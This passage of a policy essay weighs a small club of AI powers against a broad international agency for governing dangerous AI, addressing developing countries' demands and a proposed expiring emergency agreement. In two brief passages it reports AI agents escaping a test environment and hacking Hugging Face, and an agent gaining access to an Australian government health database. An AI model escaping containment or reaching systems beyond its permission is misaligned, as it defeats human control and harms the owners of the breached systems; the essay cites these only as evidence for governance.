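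The agency addresses more of the South's objections, but its major weakness is that the United States and China might not join. The United States rejects global governance of AI and voted against even an advisory panel. If it stayed out, the agency could not inspect any laboratory in the United States, however fair its voting rules. China might also hesitate to let a majority of other states order one of its companies to stop work. The club is more likely to include both countries because each would deal mainly with the other, though a two-country agreement on inspections is far from certain.

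The choice between a club and an agency resembles the dilemma that Cihon, Maas and Kemp described. A club could cover most of the dangerous AI development with few members, while an agency could cover its spread around the world but would probably have to start with milder rules. An organization might combine the two by letting a small technical board inspect and stop projects, while all members decide on trade penalties and chip access. Developing countries would then give up a say over emergencies in return for a say over the measures that affect them most.

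### Can urgent danger wait for redistribution?

Supporters of a club can reply that the South's demands, even if just, would take too long to meet. The talks on sharing pathogens have already missed one deadline. Meanwhile, company leaders and scientists have warned that AI is advancing faster than anyone can manage it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On this view, the few governments that can stop a dangerous project should agree first, which would protect poor countries too.

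The argument is strong where only a few governments need to act. The United States and China could set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other without a vote in the General Assembly, and delaying it until donors had filled a fund would help nobody. The same is true of safety tests that the two countries apply to their own companies.

This argument is much weaker as a case for a permanent organization that governs everyone. Members of the ozone treaty agreed on a fund within three years of signing it, so negotiations about money can be quick when rich countries want a result. Guterres's $3 billion is also small compared with what companies spend on AI. A small group is not necessarily quick, since the best-publicized agreement from Shenzhen, on human control of military decisions, exists only in an official's account. The main causes of delay now are rivalry between two powers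 and the American refusal to accept international rules, and both would remain if developing countries dropped their demands.

Countries without an AI industry are also exposed to the dangers of AI. On the day the Security Council discussed AI in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database. A poor country may take longer to notice such an intrusion. Australia could at least raise the matter with OpenAI and the US government, but many developing countries would have to rely on an international organization that gave them a right to be told about such incidents.

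The most likely compromise is an emergency agreement among the AI powers that expires after a fixed term, say three years, unless a wider group of states renews it. Developing countries would lose time but keep some bargaining power. The AI powers could still refuse to let the wider group decide, or make the agreement permanent, as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with that treaty in 1995. An expiry date also means that a dispute about money could end inspections when they were most needed. Governments could reduce that risk by continuing inspections after the import bans and chip restrictions lapsed.
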